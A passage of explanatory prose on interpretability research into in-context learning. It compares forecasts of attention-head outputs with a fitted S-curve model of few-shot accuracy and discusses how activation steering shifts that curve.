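The forecast beat both baselines. Its typical error in GPT-2 was 43% of a token's average distance from the centre of all the tokens, and in Gemma-2 2B it was 59%. Forecasts for two Llama models were less accurate, mainly because applying an MLP to an average state isn't the same as averaging its outputs for the individual states.

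Averages over ordinary text leave out most of what a model learns from a particular prompt. When Adler and colleagues replaced the attention outputs on few-shot prompts with predictions from average attention, the loss rose by 9.9 nats in GPT-2 and 18.0 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with about 2.4 nats in both models on ordinary text. These predictions are therefore useful mainly as a baseline for finding heads that use the context.

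How far a head departs from this baseline is a poor guide to how much the model depends on the head's output. In both models, heads departed less from the baseline on few-shot prompts than on repeated random sequences (0.37 against 0.46 in GPT-2), but replacing their outputs did more damage on the few-shot prompts. The measure also separated types of prompt better than it ranked individual prompts of the same type.

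Researchers can also forecast few-shot performance without looking inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example as evidence for one way of answering. The evidence grows more slowly as examples accumulate, so the probability p of that answer follows an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = k + b·N^(1−α)

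N is the number of examples, and k, b and α are constants. With invented values of k = −4, b = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 12% after four examples, 50% after sixteen and 88% after thirty-six. Steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, shifts the curve so that the model needs fewer or more examples to reach a given probability. If steering added 1 to z, the probability would reach 50% after nine examples instead of sixteen.

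A curve like this is the natural baseline for a circuit account that claims to predict how answers improve with more examples. None of these studies compares the two, so there is no evidence yet that knowing the heads gives a better forecast than fitting a curve to behaviour. Gao and Gao could have tested this on the eighteen-example prompts if they had forecast the margin as well as the attention. Removing half of the reader heads would test something different, because a curve fitted only to the intact model has no term for the missing heads.
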